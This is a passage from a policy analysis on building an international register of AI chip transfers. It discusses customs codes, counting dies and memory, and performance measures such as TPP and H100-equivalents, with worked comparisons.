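Countries can add their own digits to tariff codes, but these don't necessarily separate different kinds of products. U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, an updated version of the GB200 rack, under the ten-digit code 8471.50.0150 in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). Three days later it gave a Dell database server the same code in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). It had also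 used the code for a motherboard in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2019).

The quantities can also be misleading. In the GB300 case, the trays travel from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers fit them into racks for the United States. Both the trays and the finished rack fall under 8471.50. If each customs office counts the goods as they arrive, Mexico records 18 items and the United States records one, though the same 72 GPUs crossed both borders. For tariff purposes, U.S. Customs and Border Protection treats the rack as Taiwanese because assembly in Mexico does not turn the trays into a new product. A chip register could adopt the same test if it kept the arms register's origin column.

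Officials also disagree about which code applies. HMRC, the UK tax authority, classified a two-socket rack server under 8471.90 (*Information for ruling 600012079*, 2024), so servers that leave the United States under one code may enter Britain under another. In the Atlas Power case, US customs accepted the importer's code for the Nvidia board, 8473.30, but government lawyers later argued in court for 8543.90, which covers parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. The court decided on 8473.30 in January 2026, more than four years after the boards arrived.

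Estimates of the AI trade based on these codes are therefore rough. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, and finds imports of $304 billion in chips and $35 billion in servers in 2023. The chip figure includes processors unrelated to AI, while the server figure would leave out any Nvidia rack that entered under 8471.50. The United States has a narrower line for GPUs, but *Graphics processing units (GPUs)*, a page from the commercial tariff look-up service Wove, lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming GPU there along with the A100. Google's TPU is not a graphics processor, so a search of that line might miss it.

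Customs data are still a good way to find shipments worth checking. A government could pull every declaration under the codes in the table, exclude the small and cheap ones, and ask the remaining importers what they had bought. It could avoid much of this work by adding a box to its customs declaration for the model, as named on the register's list, and the number of accelerators inside. It can make this change alone, but a new six-digit code would take longer because the World Customs Organization revises the system only about every five years.

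### Dollar value as a unit

Customs declarations also state a value, so a register could record transfers in dollars. A dollar value can be reported for dies, racks and memory alike without a list of models, and faster chips usually cost more.

A dollar buys different amounts of computing power from different makers. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, which has no authoritative price. At those prices, $1 billion buys 25,000 B300s or 50,000 950DTs, and the B300s would have about 3.4 times the combined peak performance of the 950DTs in 4-bit arithmetic.

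Prices can be misleading even within one maker's range. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would track AI chips from production. At the end of that year, Reuters sources said Nvidia would charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200 (Asia Financial, *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'*). The H200 is newer and has more memory, so a register that measured transfers in dollars would rank the two chips in the wrong order.

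Company accounts are a poor substitute for customs values. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1 to 2 percent. A register that relied on billing addresses would have shown Singapore importing roughly ten times as much as it did. Shipments between two sites of the same company have no sale price, so somebody has to estimate one.

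Value is more useful as a clue. Epoch AI estimated how much memory two distributors had allegedly smuggled into China by looking for unusual rises in their monthly revenue and assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, but a similar comparison could help officials decide where to look. An optional value column on a return would also help. If an exporter declared 1,000 H100s at $300 each, far below their market price, officials should check what was shipped.

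### Dies, memory, repairs and used chips

A register that counted only packaged chips would have missed one of the largest reported breaches of US export controls. Those controls barred Huawei from having its AI chips made at TSMC, so it obtained the logic dies through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues identify the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese company, and estimate that it bought about $500 million of wafers. Sophgo denies the allegation, according to heise online. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights researchers later took apart several Ascend 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the dies.

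CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and Huawei now had them all. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two. A register of finished devices would have recorded nothing, because the dies left Taiwan as bare silicon and no finished accelerator had to cross a border. A register in dollars would have recorded very little, because Patel and colleagues estimate that $500 million of wafers was enough for about 1.85 million accelerators, or some $270 each, less than a hundredth of the price of an H100.

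The form should have a separate line for unpackaged logic dies, and it should ask for the number of dies even when they are still on the wafer. CSIS estimates that about 80 Ascend dies fit on one wafer, so 2 million dies would be only 25,000 units if the form counted wafers.

Adding the die line to the total for finished chips would count many dies twice, because they travel abroad for packaging and then come back. Suppose State A sends 200,000 dies to State B, which returns 75,000 finished chips with two dies in each. Only the 75,000 chips count as items, and they account for 150,000 dies. The other 50,000 dies may have failed in packaging, since industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of Ascend 910Cs survived it. If State B had returned only 20,000 chips, State A would have reason to ask where the rest of the dies went.

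A die line in the return would have shown at least 2 million large logic dies going to China. It might not have exposed Huawei's purchases at once, because TSMC would have named Sophgo as the customer, but officials could have asked what Sophgo was building with the dies.

High-bandwidth memory needs its own line because a shortage of it can limit how many accelerators a country can make. Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted sales, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Some stacks hold 16 GB and others 24 GB, so the form should ask for total gigabytes as well as the number of stacks.

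Memory in a package needs its own entry unless the package is a listed accelerator. The US ban covers memory stacks shipped on their own, but chips with memory attached can still go to China if their performance is low enough. Patel and colleagues believe suppliers exploited this by using weak solder to attach memory to a cheap logic die, so that Chinese companies could easily remove the memory. If exporters had to report the memory in every package whose processor fell below the chip threshold, the register would record such shipments under memory.

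Repairs can inflate the totals. If State B sends 400 broken GPUs back to State A and receives 400 working ones, its recorded imports rise by 400 although it has no more GPUs than before. Governments should report returned chips and their replacements on a separate line and leave both out of the totals, if each replacement is the same model as the chip it replaces. A different model should count as a new transfer. Otherwise, a supplier could take back 400 H100s for repair and send out 400 B200s without adding to the totals. Customs offices already handle returned goods separately in some cases. *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026), from U.S. Customs and Border Protection, lists a special code for goods returning to the United States.

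Used chips should count the same as new ones of the same model. An old H100 has the same peak performance as a new one, and a buyer who cannot get new chips may want it. Marking chips as used would help explain why a country that makes no accelerators appears as an exporter. Because a chip keeps its serial number, any record of holdings could move it from one country to the next without counting it twice. Broken chips exported as scrap are harder to deal with because the buyer might repair them or remove the memory. Exporters should report them as used unless they can show, by serial number, that they destroyed the chips before shipping.

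## Measuring a chip's performance

Each entry in the register's list of models needs a figure for the chip's speed. Chipmakers publish several figures for the same chip, and a government could report any of them in good faith.

### Four speeds for one chip

The table shows the H100's peak rates from Nvidia's specifications, in trillions of operations a second.

| Number format | Without sparsity | With sparsity |
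|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

Sparsity means that many of the numbers in a model are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so the H100 can skip those steps if developers arrange the model to have two zeros in every four numbers. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the stated rate. Developers who don't prepare their models this way don't get the higher speed.

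Reporting a chip's 8-bit rate instead of its 16-bit rate can make the same shipment look twice as large, and counting sparsity can double the figure again. If State A and State B each declare 1,000 H100s, State A would report 0.99 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is a million trillion operations a second) using the 16-bit rate without sparsity, while State B would report 3.96 exaFLOP/s, four times as much, using the 8-bit rate with sparsity. A per-chip figure of 1,979 trillion operations a second is ambiguous unless the return also states the precision and whether sparsity is counted, because it could be the 16-bit rate with sparsity or the 8-bit rate without it.

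Specialists can also mix figures with and without sparsity. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from IFP, a Washington think tank, compares servers that hold eight GPUs each. It lists an H200 server at 16 petaFLOP/s (16,000 trillion operations per second) at 8 bits, without sparsity. It lists an A100 server at 5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, but eight A100s reach only 2.5 petaFLOP/s without sparsity. The A100 figure therefore seems to include sparsity, which would make the older chip look twice as fast as it should in the comparison.

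National statistics have the same problem. China's government publishes the country's computing capacity in exaFLOP/s, and the totals appear to rest mostly on 32-bit operations, though some Chinese figures for AI computing use 16-bit ones. A thousand H100s, each performing about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, would add 0.07 exaFLOP/s to a 32-bit total but 0.99 to a 16-bit one. Anyone comparing a chip return with a national total would need to know the number format of both.

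### How the US formula works

US export rules avoid most of this confusion by using total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce Department office that writes export-control rules. Its formula is:

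TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions a second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. These steps make up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's convention of counting each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Without that convention, filers could also report the H100's 16-bit rate as about 495 trillion, and the gap between honest returns would grow from fourfold to eightfold.

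The rate on a chip's datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS, so it only needs to be multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the result is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The difference of 8 comes from rounding.

Most AI chips do about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying the rate by the bit length gives about the same result at either length. TPP also gives a sensible result for a chip that handles only 8-bit numbers, which would score zero on a form that asked for the 16-bit rate.

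A chip's TPP varies with the number format. At 32 bits the H100's TPP is only 67 × 32 = 2,144, because Nvidia built most of its arithmetic units for shorter numbers. The US rule therefore uses a chip's highest TPP in any format. It excludes the gain from sparsity and adds up all the processing units on a chip, so the TPP of a GPU with two logic dies includes both.

The next table applies the formula to other chips, using their rates without sparsity. The rates for the H20 and the two newest Nvidia GPUs come from IFP. The Huawei figure is approximate because it is calculated from IFP's estimate that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the Ascend 910C.

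| Chip | Peak rate (trillion a second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 8 | about 12,000 |
| Nvidia GPU in the GB200 | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia GPU in the GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

A chip's TPP can depend on the machine it is installed in. IFP's figures for a server with eight B200s work out to 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for each GPU, or a TPP of 36,000. The same generation of GPU reaches 40,000 in the GB200. If the list of models records the highest performance the hardware can reach, both would be listed at 40,000, and the register would slightly overstate the performance of the slower machines.

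### When the bit-length rule breaks down

The GB300's TPP of 60,000 is harder to interpret. At 8 bits, its GPU performs 5,000 trillion operations a second, the same as the GB200's GPU, which gives both a TPP of 40,000 at that precision. At 4 bits, the GB300 is three times as fast as at 8 bits, instead of the usual twice, because Nvidia strengthened its 4-bit arithmetic. This raised its TPP by half without making it faster at 8 bits.

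That gain is real only if developers can use 4-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers carry less information, so a model trained with them may turn out worse. IFP reported in December 2025 that nobody was known to have trained a flagship model in 4-bit numbers, and that most models still used 16 bits. Google and Anthropic were relying on chips that don't support 4-bit training. Early research by Nvidia suggested that 4-bit training could work for a small model, and IFP expected more companies to try it. IFP based its account partly on conversations with unnamed industry experts, and practice may have changed since.

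If 4-bit arithmetic is of little use in training, TPP overstates how much faster the newest chips are. The GPU in the GB300 is 3.8 times as fast as an H200 by TPP, but only 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits.

The choice of measure also changes comparisons between countries. IFP estimated how much more AI computing power the United States would gain than China from chips made in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. The US lead was 21 to one when IFP counted the newest chips at 8 bits and 49 to one at 4 bits. An earlier IFP estimate using TPP was 31 to one. All three figures show a very large lead, but a government could choose among them to play down or exaggerate the gap.

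A register could instead fix the format and count every chip at 8 bits. That would suit the way developers trained AI in 2025, but it would become outdated once 4-bit training was common, and some future chips might not support 8-bit arithmetic at all. It would be better for the list of models to give each chip's rate without sparsity in every format it supports. The register's staff could then calculate TPP for the headline total and publish an 8-bit total beside it. They could also recalculate old totals if training practices changed, without asking governments to file again.

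### Performance density

US rules use a second figure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area covers only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Nearly all manufacturing processes from the 16-nanometer generation onward use non-planar transistors. Memory stacks and parts that only support the package don't count.

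An H100 has one logic die of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The Ascend 910C's two dies add up to about 1,330 square millimeters, so its density is about 12,000 ÷ 1,330, or about 9. Huawei therefore needs roughly twice as much silicon as Nvidia for the same peak performance.

BIS added performance density in 2023 to stop buyers from getting around the limit on TPP. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the concern was that buyers would use many small data-center chips that together equaled a restricted one. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into five equal chips, each would have a fifth of the H100's TPP (about 3,165) and a fifth of its area (about 163 square millimeters), so its performance density would still be 19.4.

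The choice of area can greatly change a chip's performance density. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 6,000, a compute die of 500 square millimeters and a separate input-output die of 250 square millimeters. If both dies have non-planar transistors, the density is 6,000 ÷ 750 = 8. If the designer makes the input-output die on an older, planar process, its area is not counted and the density rises to 12, though the chip is no faster.

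Die area includes switched-off circuits. Nvidia made the H20 for China by disabling much of a die like the H100's, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. A designer can lower a chip's density by leaving silicon unused, but still has to pay for that silicon.

Density is less useful to a register than TPP. It could help to decide which chips are reportable, as the UN arms register uses missile range to decide which small warships to include. But density cannot measure the size of a shipment, because 10,000 H100s have the same density as one. Calculating it also requires the area of every logic die, which chipmakers don't always publish.

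### What TPP leaves out: memory

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate if data always arrive in time, which they often don't. Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), each stored in 8 bits. The model takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The H100 reads about 3.4 terabytes a second, so one user gets at most about 48 tokens a second.

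Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so generating those 48 tokens a second takes fewer than 7 trillion operations a second, well under 1 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. An operator can use more of the peak by answering many users at once, because the chip can read the model once for all of them. But each user's conversation takes up memory, and only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes are left once the model is loaded.

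The H200 has the same logic die and TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 40 percent faster and holds 141 gigabytes, which leaves 71 for conversations after a 70-gigabyte model is loaded. Nvidia reports that the H200 can run language models up to twice as fast as the H100. IFP attributes the doubling for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the extra memory capacity. That figure is the vendor's best case, and a user whose work depended mainly on how fast the chip reads its memory would gain closer to 40 percent. A state that replaced all its H100s with H200s would still report no increase in TPP.

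The H20 is a more extreme case. Its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's, yet IFP describes it as highly competitive on price for some uses of trained models. IFP estimates that buyers had installed about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Their combined TPP equals that of about 220,000 H100s, which may be a fair measure of their value for training but understates their value for answering users.

Calculation speed usually limits both training and the stage at which a finished model reads a user's question, while memory usually limits the stage at which it writes the answer. TPP is therefore a better guide to who could train a large model than to who could serve millions of users.

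### What TPP leaves out: links and software

Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, had the same peak 16-bit rate and TPP as the H100 but slower links to other chips. The original 2022 US rule tested the speed of those links, but according to Mondaq, BIS dropped that test in 2023.

Nvidia's comparisons show how much the links can matter. By TPP, the GPU in a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, but Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage for each GPU when a large model has to answer users quickly. IFP found that this claim compared 4-bit arithmetic on the newer chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the older one. The test also favored the GB200's network, which closely connects 72 GPUs, compared with eight for the H200's. When users could accept slower answers, Nvidia's claimed advantage fell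 to fivefold. When Nvidia tested a B200 at 8 bits without the large network, the advantage was 4.3-fold.

These are one company's tests of its own products, and it has a reason to favor the newer ones. Still, even the lowest result is well above the ratio expected from TPP. IFP also adjusts for price and concludes that in many cases the H200 gives nearly as much work per dollar as the newer chips. Price matters to buyers, but a register that counts devices needs a per-chip comparison.

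TPP also leaves out software, which affects how much of a chip's peak speed users can get. The Ascend 910C has about three quarters of the H100's TPP, and its memory is nearly as fast. But according to IFP, Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. IFP adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the government made it work with Huawei. One failed run isn't enough to measure the difference between the chips, and Huawei's software may improve. No register could score software with a number, since the score would change with each update and each user's skill.

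### Figures to record beside TPP

BIS itself has found TPP too narrow for some purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider sales of chips like the H200 to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must be below a limit on memory bandwidth as well as one on TPP. Applicants have to give five figures:

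- TPP
- total memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory
- interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other devices
- the amount of memory inside the package
- peak power consumption at the highest TPP

A register could copy these fields into its list of models with little change, because the rule defines the two bandwidth figures carefully. Total memory bandwidth covers the memory stacks inside the package and any separate memory chips on the board. Interconnect bandwidth is the sum of both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to other chips in the same package. An H100 has 900 gigabytes a second over Nvidia's own links and 128 over the standard connection to the rest of the server, or 1,028 in total. Memory that the chip reaches over its interconnect counts toward one total or the other, so a designer can't exclude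 it from both.

Under the same rule, an independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment and confirms every figure except power consumption. A register's technical staff could use similar tests, but a peak rate is hard to verify this way. The declaration is wrong if a chip runs faster than its declared TPP, but a chip may run slower because of poor software, or because of firmware that the maker could later replace, as Nvidia did for the mining boards in the Atlas Power case. The staff would therefore also need the chip's design specifications, such as the number of arithmetic units and the highest clock speed.

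The headline total should exclude the extra figures. The register could add up the memory bandwidth of a country's chips, but combining bandwidth with TPP in one score would require governments to agree on the relative value of training models and running them.

### Could other governments accept an American measure?

TPP is a practical measure because companies already calculate it. Exporters put it on US license applications, and chip designers report it to the factories that make their chips. These requirements also apply outside the United States, because US law covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. TSMC therefore has to consider the TPP of chips that never enter the United States.

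The 2025 rule also lets a factory with no trusted figure from the designer estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number that its process can fit in a square millimeter. In that version of the rule, a packaged chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors could escape the presumption that it was a controlled AI chip. An H100 has about 80 billion by Nvidia's count. According to the rule, the estimate can be much higher than the true number because designers rarely fill a die as densely as the process allows. Transistor counts are a poor guide to speed, but they would give the register's staff a rough check on an unlisted chip.

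TPP has remained in use through several changes of policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced national caps of 790 million TPP for many countries. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* equated this to nearly 50,000 H100s, which is consistent with the H100's TPP of 15,824. The Trump administration formally withdrew that system in November 2026, but the replacement still measures access to data centers in TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The measure is also used outside export control. The United States raised tariffs on chips in January 2026 using the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

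*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TPP, along with FLOP and FLOP/s, as a possible way to set the computing-power threshold at which an international AI agreement would apply. The paper doesn't argue that TPP is the best choice.

The first political objection to TPP is its purpose. When BIS revised the measure to its current form, it said the changes would protect national security by "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2023)). China could reasonably object to a reporting form based on that rule. Russia has already complained that states used the UN arms register to define embargoes, and a chip register that cited US export law would invite the same complaint.

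The United States can also change its rules quickly and on its own. BIS can issue export controls without the public consultation usually required. Its 2025 correction to the chip rule took effect on 11 February, three days before it appeared in print, and the bureau accepted comments afterward. That correction did not change the formula, but BIS had simplified the calculations in 2023, a year after introducing the controls. If the register's form referred to "TPP as defined in US law", the United States could change every country's totals without consulting anyone.

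The register can meet both objections simply by writing the formula into its own rules, under a neutral name if necessary, and changing it only through its own procedure. It need not mention US law or adopt any American threshold. The formula does not obviously favor any country. It multiplies two numbers from a datasheet, and a Chinese official can check the result for a Huawei chip as easily as an American can for an Nvidia one. China might still object that a peak rate overrates or underrates its chips, but it could make that objection to any common measure.

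The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, have already agreed on such a formula. They include the United States and Russia but not China. Their measure of a computer, "adjusted peak performance", multiplies each processor's rate of 64-bit operations by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (one that works on many numbers at once) and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results for all the processors in the computer. An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it scores about 31.

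Adjusted peak performance suits scientific simulations on supercomputers, which need high-precision arithmetic. It is a poor measure for AI because a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic could score close to zero and still train large models. The Wassenaar members have apparently not adopted total processing performance (TPP), and any one of them can block it because they decide by consensus. Smaller groups of states do align their control lists outside that process. For example, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the United States matched its partners' controls on several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items. It is less clear whether any partner's own list uses TPP.

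A register may be able to open before every government accepts TPP as its measure. If returns list only device models and quantities, a government can file without using TPP, and the staff can calculate the totals from the public list. A state that disputes the formula could publish its own totals from the same data.

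## Converting different chips into H100-equivalents

The register's staff can work out a country's total in TPP from its device counts, but few readers would know what to make of a figure such as 674 million TPP. Analysts usually express such totals as a number of Nvidia H100s, which here would be about 42,600. To get that number, the staff choose a measure, divide the chip's value on that measure by the H100's, and multiply by the number of chips:

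H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's value ÷ H100's value)

Google's TPUv7, for example, performs 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion. The ratio is 2.33, so 10,000 TPUv7s count as 23,300 H100-equivalents. If the staff chose memory size instead, they would divide 192 gigabytes by the H100's 80 and get 24,000. The two measures give similar results for the TPUv7 but can give very different results for other chips.

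### How Epoch AI and IFP define the unit

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates, converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak 8-bit rate without sparsity. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit numbers because it believes major AI labs now use them widely to train and run models. Epoch AI (2026) uses the same definition in the data it launched this fall on the computing power of the largest AI developers.

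Epoch AI mentions TPP as an alternative and says the choice rarely matters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study whose data Epoch AI publishes, used the 16-bit rate, which for most chips gives the same ratio to an H100.

The choice does matter for Nvidia's newest chips, as two reports from the Institute for Progress (IFP) show. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) converted chips by TPP and used the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack, as its reference. It estimated 2025 US production at 3.67 million B300-equivalents, or 13.9 million H100-equivalents, so one B300 was worth about 3.8 H100s. Two months later, IFP switched to the 8-bit rate, which makes a B300 worth only 2.5 H100s. TPP had not been a problem in October because that report's main comparison was between the B300 and a cut-down version for China, and both support 4-bit arithmetic.

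The two methods differ less over a whole year's output, because it includes older chips. In October, IFP assumed that Nvidia would sell 2.97 million Blackwell GPUs and 743,000 H100s in 2025. Those chips come to about 8.8 million H100-equivalents by TPP, and about 7.5 million, or 14 percent less, by the average 8-bit rate that IFP gave for Blackwells in December. The gap will grow as the B300 replaces older models. The B300 already accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

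The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so a comparison that favored the B300 even more could divide the B300's 4-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate. One B300 would then count as 7.6 H100s. IFP argues that comparisons of this kind overstate the newer chip's advantage. Chips of the H100's generation can store a model in 4-bit numbers and calculate in 8 bits, which provides much of the same benefit when the model is generating answers.

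### A conversion table for six chips

The first table lists the specifications used in the conversion, most of which come from the chips' makers. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit rate, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. The table uses the lower figure, in line with the chip's estimated TPP.

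| Chip | 8-bit rate (trillion a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 80 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 141 |
| Nvidia B300 (in the GB300) | 5,000 | 60,000 | 8.0 | 288 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,614 | 36,912 | 7.37 | 192 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 3.2 | 128 |
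| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 5.3 | 192 |

Dividing each row by the H100's row gives the number of H100s that one chip is worth.

| Chip | By 8-bit rate | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia B300 (in the GB300) | 2.53 | 3.79 | 2.39 | 3.60 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
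| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 2.40 |

The H20's value in H100-equivalents varies most with the measure used. It counts as about a seventh of an H100 by TPP but more than one by memory bandwidth, an eightfold difference. Nvidia designed it to comply with a US rule that limited calculation speed but not memory. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and IFP replied that it outperforms the H100 at running trained models. Both can be right, since Lutnick's ranking fits the first two columns and IFP's claim fits the last two. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power but only 20 percent faster memory.

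The accuracy of a conversion table depends on the chip specifications it uses. You et al. found that published 16-bit rates for Huawei's older Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, depending on the version. One 910B therefore counts as 0.28 to 0.40 H100-equivalents, and a shipment of 100,000 could count as anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000.

The register would have to say which version of the H100 is the reference. The figures above are for the version that goes into most eight-GPU servers, but Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card, which performs about 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If the first version is the reference, an importer of 1,000 of these cards would have only about 760 H100-equivalents.

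### One year's imports, counted five ways

Suppose that in one year State A imports 100,000 H20s, 20,000 H200s and 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, and State B imports 20,000 B300s and 10,000 TPUv7s. The next table converts both states' imports into H100-equivalents using the ratios above.

| Unit | State A | State B | Larger importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 130,000 | 30,000 | State A |
| H100-equivalents by 8-bit rate | 42,600 | 73,900 | State B |
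| H100-equivalents by TPP | 42,600 | 99,100 | State B |
| H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth | 157,200 | 69,800 | State A |
| H100-equivalents by memory size | 171,200 | 96,000 | State A |

State A's total is four times as large when the same imports are counted by memory size instead of TPP. State B's total changes less because its chips have a better balance of speed and memory. A newspaper could use the same two returns to report that State B imported either more than twice or less than half as much computing power as State A. The TPP row suits a government worried about training, and the bandwidth row suits one worried about how many users a country can serve.

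The same problem arises with China's imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, while legal imports of H20s came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by calculation speed, smuggling brought in about three times as much as the legal H20 trade.

Measured by memory bandwidth, the order is probably reversed, with H20s ahead of smuggled chips. IFP's estimate of 1.46 million H20s is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would reach only 1.1 million H100-equivalents even if all were Blackwells. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, and near its upper end of about 1.1 million chips, smuggling could still exceed the H20 total. But an official using the central estimates to decide whether to focus on catching smugglers or tightening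 licenses could reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure.

Growth rates also depend on the measure. According to the summaries on its *AI chips* page, Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 of how well hardware runs trained models, taking into account memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Before a register could use such an index, governments would have to agree on the kind of work it assumes.

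### Why analysts use it anyway

The H100-equivalent lets people compare and add up different chips. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, or roughly 800,000. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer TPUs are faster, so a count of devices would have understated the growth. The unit also allows a world total across Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million.

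An H100-equivalent total contains the same information as a TPP or 8-bit total, because a single division converts one into the other, but it is easier to remember. Journalists and officials have a rough idea of what an H100 is and what it costs. Analysts outside Epoch AI already use the unit, so a register that adopted it could compare its totals with theirs from the first year.

The peak rates of different chips can be added together, but a higher total does not always mean more useful work. Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper.

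The unit's most serious weakness is that it doesn't show which measure was used. Someone who reads "42,600 H100-equivalents" can't tell whether the analyst divided by TPP, the 8-bit rate or memory bandwidth. A legal limit stated in this unit would be ambiguous in the same way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which would allow 106 H20s by TPP but only 13 by memory bandwidth.

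Sources also use different reference chips, and the conversion between them depends on the metric. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an estimate by the think tank CNAS that a US rule would let China buy up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is also 900,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, because the two chips calculate at the same speed, but about 1.3 million by memory bandwidth.

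Some governments will dislike a unit named after an American company's product, just as they may dislike a formula taken from US law. The register can again choose a neutral name, such as "standard chip unit", and define the unit as 15,832 TPP. Using that exact figure instead of rounding it to 16,000 would let readers compare the register's totals with existing estimates in H100-equivalents.

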